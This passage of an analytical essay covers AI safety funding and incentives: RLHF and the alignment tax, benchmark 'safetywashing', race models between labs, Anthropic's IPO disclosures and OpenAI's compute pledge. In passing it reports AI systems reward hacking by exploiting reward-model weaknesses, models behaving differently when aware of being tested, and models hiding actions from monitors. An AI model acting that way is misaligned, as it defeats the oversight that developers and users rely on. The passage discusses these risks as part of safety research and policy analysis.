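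In their method, a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards it assigns to clips A and B, then

P(person prefers A) = e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

A clip that scores two points more than its rival should win about 88% of the time. The reward model is fitted to the recorded choices, while the main system learns to increase the predicted reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People had to keep giving judgements throughout training to prevent the system from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, a form of reward hacking.

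OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting models, called InstructGPT. The team first trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate examples of good answers written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the imitating model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for departing too far from how it answered before this stage.

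Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, which suggests that part of the gain came from making GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

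InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but no fewer without that request, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when someone asked it to be. During training, the contractors had put helpfulness to the user first. The method therefore reduced one kind of accident, in which a model fails to do what its user wants, but raised the risk of misuse.

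### The alignment tax

The *alignment tax* is the extra cost, or lost performance, of an aligned model compared with an unaligned one. It can be written as two fractions:

cost tax = cost of alignment training ÷ cost of the unaligned model

performance tax = (unaligned score − aligned score) ÷ unaligned score

According to Ouyang and colleagues, pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a million billion calculations a second. Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6% as much computation. Adding the 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the imitation stage brings the total to 1.8%. This leaves out the contractors' pay and the experimental runs, but the researchers put the whole cost, including both, at a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost.

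The performance tax was initially much larger. RLHF made the models worse at several standard tests that had little to do with what customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the losses by mixing some of the original pretraining data into the reinforcement learning. The scores below are for the largest models, with a few worked examples in the prompt. The last column shows the improved version's tax, calculated with the formula, and a negative tax is a gain.

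| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining data | Remaining tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | −0.3% |
| Reading with reasoning (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 5.5% |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 7.9% |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | −3.7% |

Adding pretraining data did not always work this well. Without worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score still fell from 27.5 to 15.2, an alignment tax of 45%. The size of the tax therefore depends on the test and how it is run.

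People preferred the aligned model on the tasks customers cared about, so the alignment tax on those tasks was negative. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was better value for those tasks than training larger ones. They wanted a low tax for safety reasons, since developers might not adopt a method that makes their models worse. The dispute over RLHF is largely about a side effect of a low tax. A method that improves the product also gives developers a reason to use it that is unrelated to safety, and brings in money they can spend on stronger models.

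InstructGPT's 1.8% is also a poor guide to the tax on a lab today. Anthropic's figure of about 6% of research and development compute for safety would mean a tax of about 6.4% on the remaining compute (6 ÷ 94). That figure covers a company's safety research, while InstructGPT's covers one model's training. Neither includes delays, and Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run may be a larger tax than either.

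### Christiano's defence and the replies

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, led OpenAI's work on applying RLHF to language models for part of the period before InstructGPT. In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT launched, he defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). He argued that researchers had to build a basic solution before they could make progress on harder problems. In his view, it is difficult to convince anyone that a failure would survive RLHF if nobody has tried RLHF. He also argued that more ambitious methods such as debate need a way to learn from expensive human judgements, so RLHF work would help with them too.

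He thought RLHF research had sped up AI progress only a little, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, safety researchers were a small part of the field, and other people would have developed RLHF before long. He also thought that holding it back might have led people to underestimate what AI could do, then catch up in a rush. His reasoning relied on the belief that most effective safety work will happen on systems much closer to being dangerous, which is a version of the argument that safety researchers need access to frontier models. If most useful safety research can be done on weaker models, slowing down would harm that research less than he assumed.

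Christiano later made what he called a wild guess about how much his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had accelerated AI. He thought it might have put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He guessed that it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought this estimate was much too low. He argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that was easy for anyone to use, released when most people had not noticed how much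 language models had improved. He thought a version trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

The evidence on this point was weak. OpenAI had offered customers one model trained mainly by imitation and then, a few days before releasing ChatGPT, another trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. Other commenters noted that the two might also have differed in their data or in other parts of their training. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, as an example of what happens without RLHF, and called it "economically unviable". But he relied on someone else's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

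Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they compared numbers. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that range and guessed that such an increase would bring artificial general intelligence one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. The critic thought investment prompted by ChatGPT would be three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general intelligence. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks by that factor gives an acceleration of three to ten weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, an effect this kind of estimate would not include.

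In another objection, one commenter argued that if, as claimed, somebody would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, good or bad. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and in a different way matters, as it does in most of science. This is a fair reply, but if having RLHF early helped safety researchers, it also helped companies, so the reply applies to the harm as well as the benefit.

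On these numbers, RLHF probably sped up AI development by between a few days and a few months. That seems acceptable for a method that so much later alignment work has built on. But the estimates are guesses, and Christiano was judging his own career. The estimates also leave out the possibility that experience with RLHF helped labs move sooner to reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming.

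Christiano wrote that researchers should justify a project by showing that it helps with an important failure, and that a link to alignment was not enough. He did not claim that all RLHF work was good for safety. Applying his standard requires someone who can tell which projects meet it.

### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to distinguish safety progress from capability improvements by measurement. The title is their term for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. Labs often report a new model's scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as honesty or fairness. If a score rises whenever a model gets bigger, a higher score is no evidence that safety research achieved anything.

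They began by giving 26 chat models a capability score, based on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the combination of columns along which the models differ most. A model's position along that combination is its capability score:

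capability score of a model = sum over all tests of (rescaled result × weight of the test)

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Ren and colleagues then used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they have no consistent relationship, and a negative value means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

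| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
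| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely tracked capability. The worst affected areas included alignment with human preferences, truthfulness and scalable oversight, which are central to the labs' work on accidents. Tests of what a model knows about good behaviour, which is mostly what ETHICS measures, tended to follow capability, while tests of how a model behaves often did not. Ren and colleagues warned against relying on this distinction without checking how closely each new test tracks capability.

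Their best example of how a safety measure can mislead is about calibration, which means being as confident as one's accuracy justifies. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure, while another is right 60% of the time and says it is 60% sure. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a popular measure in which lower is better, adds a second term to the calibration error:

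accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The Brier score gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated when it isn't. Across the language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

### What the correlations cannot show

A safety method can greatly improve a model's score on a benchmark even when scores on that benchmark correlate with capability across models. TruthfulQA scores track capability closely in Ren and colleagues' comparison. But when Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 on TruthfulQA for the InstructGPT paper, the 1.3-billion-parameter version gave truthful and informative answers 19% of the time and the 175-billion version 25%, a gain of only six percentage points from a more than hundredfold increase in size. RLHF raised the larger model's score to 69%.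 The two papers' results don't contradict each other, because they used different forms of the test and Ren and colleagues' models had already had training of this kind.

A high correlation between safety and capability can be a sign of success, because safety will start to rise with capability if a safety method becomes standard and works better in stronger models. Ren and colleagues recognise this, and suggest that researchers should then move on to problems that scale will not solve. Nor does a low correlation prove that a safety test is good, since a useless test would also be unrelated to capability.

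Ren and colleagues' results also depend on the models they compared, which were chat models available in 2024. Richer companies may have spent more on both compute and safety training, which would make the two appear connected. The relationships may also have changed since 2024. For example, sycophancy got worse with capability in those models, but it may not in models trained against it. The study did not cover interpretability or the detection of hidden faults planted in a model, because those fields had no well-established benchmarks.

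Ren and colleagues also concluded that alignment theory, which they define as reasoning from abstract arguments to research priorities, is a counterproductive guide. Their data support this less clearly. The data show that such arguments are bad at predicting which benchmark scores will correlate with capability, but a failure can be important before anyone has a good benchmark for it. One example is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. A high score on a question-and-answer test would do little to rule it out.

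Their results fit DeepMind's distinction between mistakes and misalignment. Greater capability reduces mistakes, so scores on a benchmark that mostly counts them will improve even without safety research. A lab that reports only such benchmarks has shown very little about whether its model does what people intend when it could do otherwise.

### Judging a proposed project

The most useful question a board or funder can ask about a proposed safety project is often whether the company would do it anyway for commercial reasons. InstructGPT could probably be justified as a product project today. It can still be useful for safety, but a lab should not present it as a sacrifice or as the main evidence that safety gets enough money. The answer can also change over time. Human feedback for simulated robots had no obvious customers in 2017, but five years later the same method was improving a commercial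 product.

The project should also lower accident risk at a fixed level of capability. Researchers can test this by comparing a model with and without their method and checking that its general ability stays about the same, much as Chen and colleagues did. If a model becomes safer only because it becomes more capable, the gain must be weighed against any new harm the extra capability allows. A fair test would also include situations where the model can get a good score by misbehaving.

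Most interpretability research can probably start on an open model rather than the newest one, and researchers can check later whether the results carry over. A test of whether a monitor can catch a frontier model hiding its actions has to use a model capable of hiding them. Even then, the lab has often trained that model already, so the researchers need early access to it and time to finish before the next one arrives. A lab that says it must train a stronger model for safety should be able to name the experiment that its current model is too weak for.

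## How competition and revenue push on safety spending

A lab may fund fewer safety projects than its own staff think it should, even when managers and researchers agree on which projects are worth doing. Chips and engineers assigned to safety are unavailable for the next product, and a lab that falls behind loses customers, investors and recruits. Each lab can want the whole industry to be more careful and still limit its own safety spending because it expects its competitors to limit theirs.

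### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model, two years before OpenAI existed. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score wins:

score = c − s

Precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

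Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let D be the leader's advantage. Once the leader has chosen its safety level s, the rival can let it win. The leader then succeeds with probability s, so this is worth

s × (1 − e)

to the rival. Or the rival can cut corners until its own score is higher. It starts D behind, so its safety has to fall just below s − D. Its own success is worth 1, which makes this option worth almost s − D. Cutting corners pays if

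s − D > s × (1 − e)

and this simplifies to s > D ÷ e. The leader can afford safety of D/e, or full safety if D/e is 1 or more. If it is any more careful than that, the rival gains by cutting corners and overtakes it.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.4 without giving the rival a reason to undercut it, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. At that level, the rival's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it lets the leader win (0.4 × 0.5) or wins by cutting its own safety to 0.2. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the rival would expect 0.3 from conceding and 0.4 from undercutting, so it would undercut. Halving enmity to 0.25 or doubling the lead to 0.4 would let the leader raise its safety to 0.8, which lowers the chance of disaster to 20%.

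Everyone in this example understands the danger and cares about it. The leader's staff could be right that a 60% chance of disaster is terrible for everyone, including the leader, and management could also be right that any more caution would let an even less careful team win the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also studied races with more teams, in which each team's capability is set at random. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.

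| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

In the model, extra teams add danger when capabilities are public, because with more teams the second-best is usually closer to the best. The race is safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals', because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risks. This is an argument against having labs publish how fast their AI systems are improving. But the model covers only information about capability, so it can't show whether a lab could calm its rivals by proving how careful it was being.

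### Where real labs differ

The model describes a single race with one prize. Real labs have been releasing stronger models every few months for years, and a lab in second place still has customers. Labs can also learn from accidents they survive. The model is therefore too pessimistic about ordinary competition for sales. It fits better if labs believe that the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement will leave the rest permanently behind.

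The model also overstates how much safety reduces competitiveness, because it assumes that every unit of safety takes away a unit of competitiveness. A reader in a forum discussion of the paper, *ai arms race*, objected that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. InstructGPT supports this, since people preferred its answers to GPT-3's. The race model better describes work on rare failures, which customers would not notice.

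The model is too optimistic in two other ways. In it, a team suffers as much from a disaster as anyone else, whereas a company's shareholders can lose only what the company is worth, and most of the harm from a very large accident would fall on other people. The teams also know exactly how safe they are, but a real lab could be much less safe than it thinks. Anthropic, for example, admitted to investors that its models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety.

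The model also leaves out revenue. Income from one AI system pays for the computing power to train the next, so a lab that slows down this year may be weaker next year as well.

In real labs, as in the model, a small lead (D) and a strong dislike of a rival's success (e) probably both reduce how cautious a leader can be, though D/e is not a sound basis for forecasting the chance of a catastrophe. The leading American labs are often only months apart, which makes D small. With China as the rival, e is large for anyone who thinks, as Amodei does, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

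### What a careful lab gains

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treated safety as a problem of cooperation between companies that mostly want the same outcome. They identified five conditions that make a company more likely to be careful if others are:

- *high trust*: it expects the others to keep their side;
- *shared upside*: it gains a lot if everyone is careful;
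- *low exposure*: it loses little if it is careful and the others are not;
- *low advantage*: it gains little by cheating on careful rivals;
- *shared downside*: it suffers if everyone is careless.

They thought companies often misjudge these conditions, for instance by caring too much about their position relative to others and too little about what everyone could gain. Correcting such mistakes would help even if nobody's real interests changed.

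Several ordinary commercial forces also push labs towards safety, most obviously demand from customers. In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that it believed the market would reward reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, Reuters, 2026) reports that it also told them the returns on its safety investments were unclear. Both can be true, since customers pay mainly for the reliability they can see.

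The threat of lawsuits should make a company careful about harm it would have to pay for. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that people could sue it over harm its models cause. The threat works well for moderate accidents, but once the damage exceeds everything a company owns, further damage costs the company nothing more.

Insurers normally give companies a reason to prevent accidents. They charge careful customers less and may insist on inspections, as they do with factories and ships. However, Anthropic said the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be so large that it could not get cover, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. So there may be no insurer with a reason to check how a lab guards against the worst accidents.

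AI labs partly share a reputation. Anthropic warned, in a passage quoted by Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, that a serious incident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. This is what Askell and colleagues call a shared downside. It gives each lab a reason to care about its rivals' safety, and so to support common standards. But it also means that a careful lab can suffer for another lab's accident, which reduces the benefit it gets from its own care.

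Recruitment may be the strongest of these forces, because few people can do this work and many of them have strong views about safety. Amodei's case for Anthropic relies heavily on recruitment.

### The race to the top

Amodei uses *race to the top* to describe a process in which one company shows that a responsible practice is feasible, and something like market pressure then leads rivals to copy it. He does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He adds that when a company publishes detailed analyses of risk, the public can also better oversee the whole industry.

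Amodei's best evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of a particular practice. Amodei asks each of these recruits to tell the companies they turned down about it. Almost without fail, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. He sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the media, and he compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He thinks people underestimate the effect because no one coordinates it.

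This mechanism is plausible. If safety attracts good engineers, a lab regains some of the speed it loses to its precautions. But job candidates can respond only to practices they know about. They can easily see a published policy, which is also fairly easy for rivals to copy, but they find it much harder to compare how much compute two labs give their safety teams or how often managers overrule safety researchers. Amodei also reports that rivals became interested, but not that they adopted the practice or kept it up when it became expensive.

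A leading company speeds up the field, as Amodei admits, but it can also do more to raise other companies' standards. He writes that this race to the top still works for a company that isn't in front, but less powerfully. That concession matters more than he suggests, because a lab could give up some of its lead and keep some of its influence. A board would need to know how much influence the lab would lose, and Amodei gives no estimate.

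Critics think the acceleration outweighs the good the example does, because each additional company at the frontier puts pressure on the others to hurry. The race model gives a rough estimate of this effect. With public capabilities and the values in the table, adding a third team to a race between two raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 75%. A careful newcomer would have to improve everyone's safety enough to lower that chance by more than eight percentage points to do any net good. Amodei believes Anthropic has done more than enough to meet this condition, while his critics believe it has fallen far short.

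Some critics also doubt that a lab can stay careful while remaining at the frontier. Investors and suppliers of computing power have to justify enormous spending, and they have a lot of influence over a lab that needs more money and computing power. The critics argue that if only profit-maximising companies can keep up, a safety-minded founder will eventually have to act like any other chief executive or drop out. This does not always hold, since Anthropic has delayed training a model to its own disadvantage. But the critics' account of the pressure is fair, and Anthropic had to describe that pressure to investors in October 2026.

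### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is therefore a useful check on what the company says elsewhere. Such documents have their own biases, because lawyers include every danger they can think of to prevent later complaints. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that a long list of risks is normal. Anthropic's list ran to 93 pages, though, compared with 38 in the earlier filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI.

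The prospectus discusses revenue more directly than any of Amodei's essays. Wang and Soni, who saw a draft in September, report that Anthropic said new models drove customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue. It said a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was inherent to staying at the frontier. It also called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. It did not disclose how much it spent on safety research.

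Anthropic's 2026 results suggest that customers react quickly when a lab's models fall behind. Its revenue rose 47%, from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, but it had more than doubled the quarter before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled in the third quarter against OpenAI and others, partly because people disliked several of its new models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that the season hurt sales. If he is right about the models, being slightly behind for a few months was enough to slow Anthropic's revenue growth.

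In November, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Four quarters of revenue at the latest level would total about $68 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported Anthropic's warning that slower growth could leave it short of cash, because it charges mostly by use while many of its costs are fixed. A lab in this position has to keep selling more AI to pay for chips it has already ordered.

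By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, so it could pay for a delay of some weeks or months. The pressure comes more from investors' expectations. Some investors had valued the company at about $2 trillion and cut that to about $1.5 trillion after seeing a few financial details, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). By November, the top of the offered price range implied a valuation of about $1.02 trillion. Such changes directly affect employees who own shares. Special classes of shares leave control with the founders and a trust, so new shareholders cannot easily force a change of policy, but a low share price still makes it more expensive to raise money and to hire.

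Anthropic told investors that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. He also thought the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to look like a normal business.

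The contrast with the essays is sharpest on AI that builds AI. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also warned investors that using AI in its own research might make its models' capabilities "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the corresponding safety measures. Models could also pass on their flaws to the models they help build, and CBS News reports that Anthropic said such flaws would be difficult to detect or correct. Yet within weeks of the filing, Amodei published principles for legislation that include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

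A company can consistently believe that it must close the loop on self-improvement while its rivals are allowed to, and also want a law that stops everyone from doing so. An amended filing on 2 November mentioned possible human review of decisions in some research and development, so Anthropic was at least considering a small step of its own. But its business plan gives it a strong interest in what counts as "full" self-improvement, and lawmakers should expect it to argue for a limit that allows most of that plan.

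The timing of Anthropic's releases raises similar suspicion. It released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models on 9 November, the day before it announced the price range for its shares. Anthropic promoted the November models for their cost and speed, so their release is weak evidence that it was pushing capabilities as hard as before, but it does show that the company was not willing to interrupt sales.

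### Slowing down together

If a lab cannot be very cautious on its own, the obvious remedy is for all labs to slow down at once. Several people inside the industry proposed this in 2026. Lab employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July. In September, Pachocki suggested that the labs share capability thresholds, and Amodei set out a three-step plan. Amodei added his principles for legislation in November, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a post on the 30th. Three labs are also planning a joint standards body.

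The two-team example shows why an agreement is attractive and why it might break down. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, racing gives the leader an expected value of 0.4 and the rival 0.2. If both agree to take full precautions, the leader still wins and the AI is certain to work, so the leader gets 1 and the rival gets 0.5. However, if the leader keeps its promise, the rival can cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and get nearly 0.8, which is nearly 0.3 more than it would get by complying. Knowing this, the leader may not keep its promise either.

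The agreement would hold if the rival faced a penalty of at least 0.3 for cheating and inspections that would catch any cheating. Lower enmity reduces the penalty needed. If enmity is 0.25, the rival gets 0.75 from keeping the agreement and 0.8 from cheating, so even a small penalty would be enough. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the rival gains nothing by cheating, and the agreement holds without a penalty.

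Amodei's September plan would affect several of these quantities. The first step is to put evaluators inside each lab with access similar to an employee's, which would make cheating easier to detect. The second is for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together. This could provide the penalty, and would also help with competition law, under which private agreements between rivals to hold back products can be illegal. In the third step, the United States would seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls on advanced chips. Coordination should lower enmity and export controls should preserve the lead, so in the model both allow more safety. In practice the two may conflict, because China has good reason to see the controls as hostile.

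The November principles would put more of this into law. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The first three principles mostly produce information. Everyone could be satisfied with them while every lab still moved at the speed of the fastest, so the proposal's success depends on the last two. Those would limit AI self-improvement and create a more general power to control the pace of frontier development.

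A voluntary letter carries no penalty, but the people who signed it are the workers the labs compete to hire. If enough of them would leave a lab that broke an agreement, the loss of staff could act as a penalty. This would probably work better in San Francisco than in Beijing, and better when the breach is public.

Another difficulty with shared thresholds is that the leading lab reaches them first and has to wait while the others catch up, whereas a speed limit slows every lab by a similar amount and keeps their order the same. Waiting is fairer to the followers, but it shrinks the lead. If the agreement then collapses, the labs will be racing from about the same position, which is when the model predicts the least safety. Leaders will therefore tend to prefer speed limits and followers will tend to prefer thresholds, and both can present their preference as a safety argument.

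Membership is a further problem for any standards body. A body with three members leaves out at least two of the five companies that matter most here, along with every Chinese lab. It could still be useful if labs outside it wanted to meet its standards to win customers or avoid blame. But if those labs took the business that members turned away, the members would come under pressure to relax the standards.

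### Whether joint rules protect the leaders

Companies that are ahead have an obvious interest in rules that keep things as they are. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that some people think Amodei wants to slow AI progress and "shut out the competition". In a piece linked from the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the columnist Hiltzik argues that governments should regulate AI, but that the system proposed by the big AI companies is "tantamount to self-regulation".

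Rules can be criticised for shutting out competitors or for amounting to self-regulation, and a rule can have one fault without the other. Rules shut out competitors when they cost a small company as much as a large one. An audit or a resident team of evaluators is a minor expense for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue but could ruin a start-up. A general slowdown also lets the leading companies keep selling their existing models while nobody is allowed to overtake them. Self-regulation raises the opposite worry, that the rules will hardly bind anyone because the companies will write and interpret them.

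The race model makes the first charge harder to dismiss, because it implies that lower accident risk may come with less competition. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge. But less competition has harms that the model leaves out, such as higher prices and a few companies with great power over everyone else.

But some of these proposals would hurt the companies making them. If Mowshowitz has understood Anthropic's plan correctly, a strict limit on recursive self-improvement would stop the company from doing what it most wants to do. A pause in training is also most expensive for a lab that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computers. And a self-interested proposal can still be right, as with seat belt laws, which seat belt manufacturers presumably supported.

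Lawmakers can reduce the problem by starting duties at a level of compute or capability that only the largest developers reach, so that a start-up has no compliance costs until its models become dangerous. They can also set the strictest limits for whichever developer is ahead, and have someone other than the labs decide what counts as a breach. A standards body run by three labs looks weakest on this last point. If a lab supports a rule but cannot name a planned training run or release of its own that the rule would have stopped, the rule probably burdens its competitors more than it burdens the lab.

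## Deciding how much compute and staff safety research gets

Without shared binding rules, each lab divides its chips and engineers as it likes. At OpenAI, very few people make that decision. Greg Brockman, its president, said on a Bloomberg podcast in September 2026 that allocating compute was the hardest problem in the company, according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026). He said he does as little of it as possible and leaves research compute to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, or to Pachocki. In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen discusses ranking 300 projects in a 500-person lab. In such a ranking, a safety project competes with every idea for a better model, and the people judging it are also responsible for keeping OpenAI at the frontier. A budget fixed beforehand protects safety research from some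 of this competition.

### Share, sum or requirement

The simplest way to budget for safety research is to give it a fixed share of the lab's compute, say 10%. Its budget then grows with the lab, and nobody has to argue for it again each year. But a fixed share also gives managers a reason to reclassify borderline projects, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, as safety research, which lets them reach 10% without running any new experiments. And the share stays at 10% even if a new model turns out to be much riskier than the last one.

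A lab can promise safety research a fixed sum of dollars or chip-hours. Researchers can plan around it, and it protects them in a bad year. It also rewards efficiency, because a team that uses less of the budget on each experiment can run more of them. But a sum that looks generous when the lab announces it can become trivial within a few years if the lab's total compute keeps multiplying.

The third approach starts from a safety requirement. The lab decides what evidence it needs before a model can advance, then allocates enough compute and staff to produce it. OpenAI moved in this direction in 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can advance from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches customers. The company also introduced safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use)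 and began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Under this approach, the managers of a capability project have their own reason to want safety work funded, since their model cannot advance without it.

They also have a reason to want the cheapest evidence that will pass, or a weaker requirement. This kind of budget funds only what the next review calls for. Research on how to supervise systems much smarter than people could lose its funding every year because the next model isn't yet that smart. A lab therefore probably needs one budget for testing and monitoring, which rises with the requirements, and a guaranteed minimum for research that no current requirement covers. OpenAI once promised such a minimum.

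### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Ten months later, OpenAI had dissolved the team. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as its co-leader, wrote in posts quoted by Entrepreneur that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

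Later that month, Fortune reported that the team had never come close to receiving 20%. Several people familiar with its work said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, and that nobody had clearly defined how to calculate the 20%.

OpenAI's answers changed over the summer. According to Entrepreneur's summary, Altman and Brockman first replied to Leike that the company had raised awareness of AI's risks and had been deploying its systems safely. This addressed his complaint about priorities but didn't mention compute. After a group of senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its compute pledge, the company told them it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company, not one team. Altman then wrote publicly that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company.

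This explanation is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which described the new team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Counting all safety work makes the pledge much easier to meet, because a lab has to test and filter its products anyway. But Altman also dropped the words "secured to date", which makes the pledge far larger.

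### What "secured to date" is worth

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year when it made the pledge, and its compute then tripled every year. The table compares three readings of the pledge, with the share of each year's compute in brackets.

| Year | Total compute | 20% of first-year capacity, reserved every year | 20% of one year's capacity, spread over four years | 20% of each year's compute |
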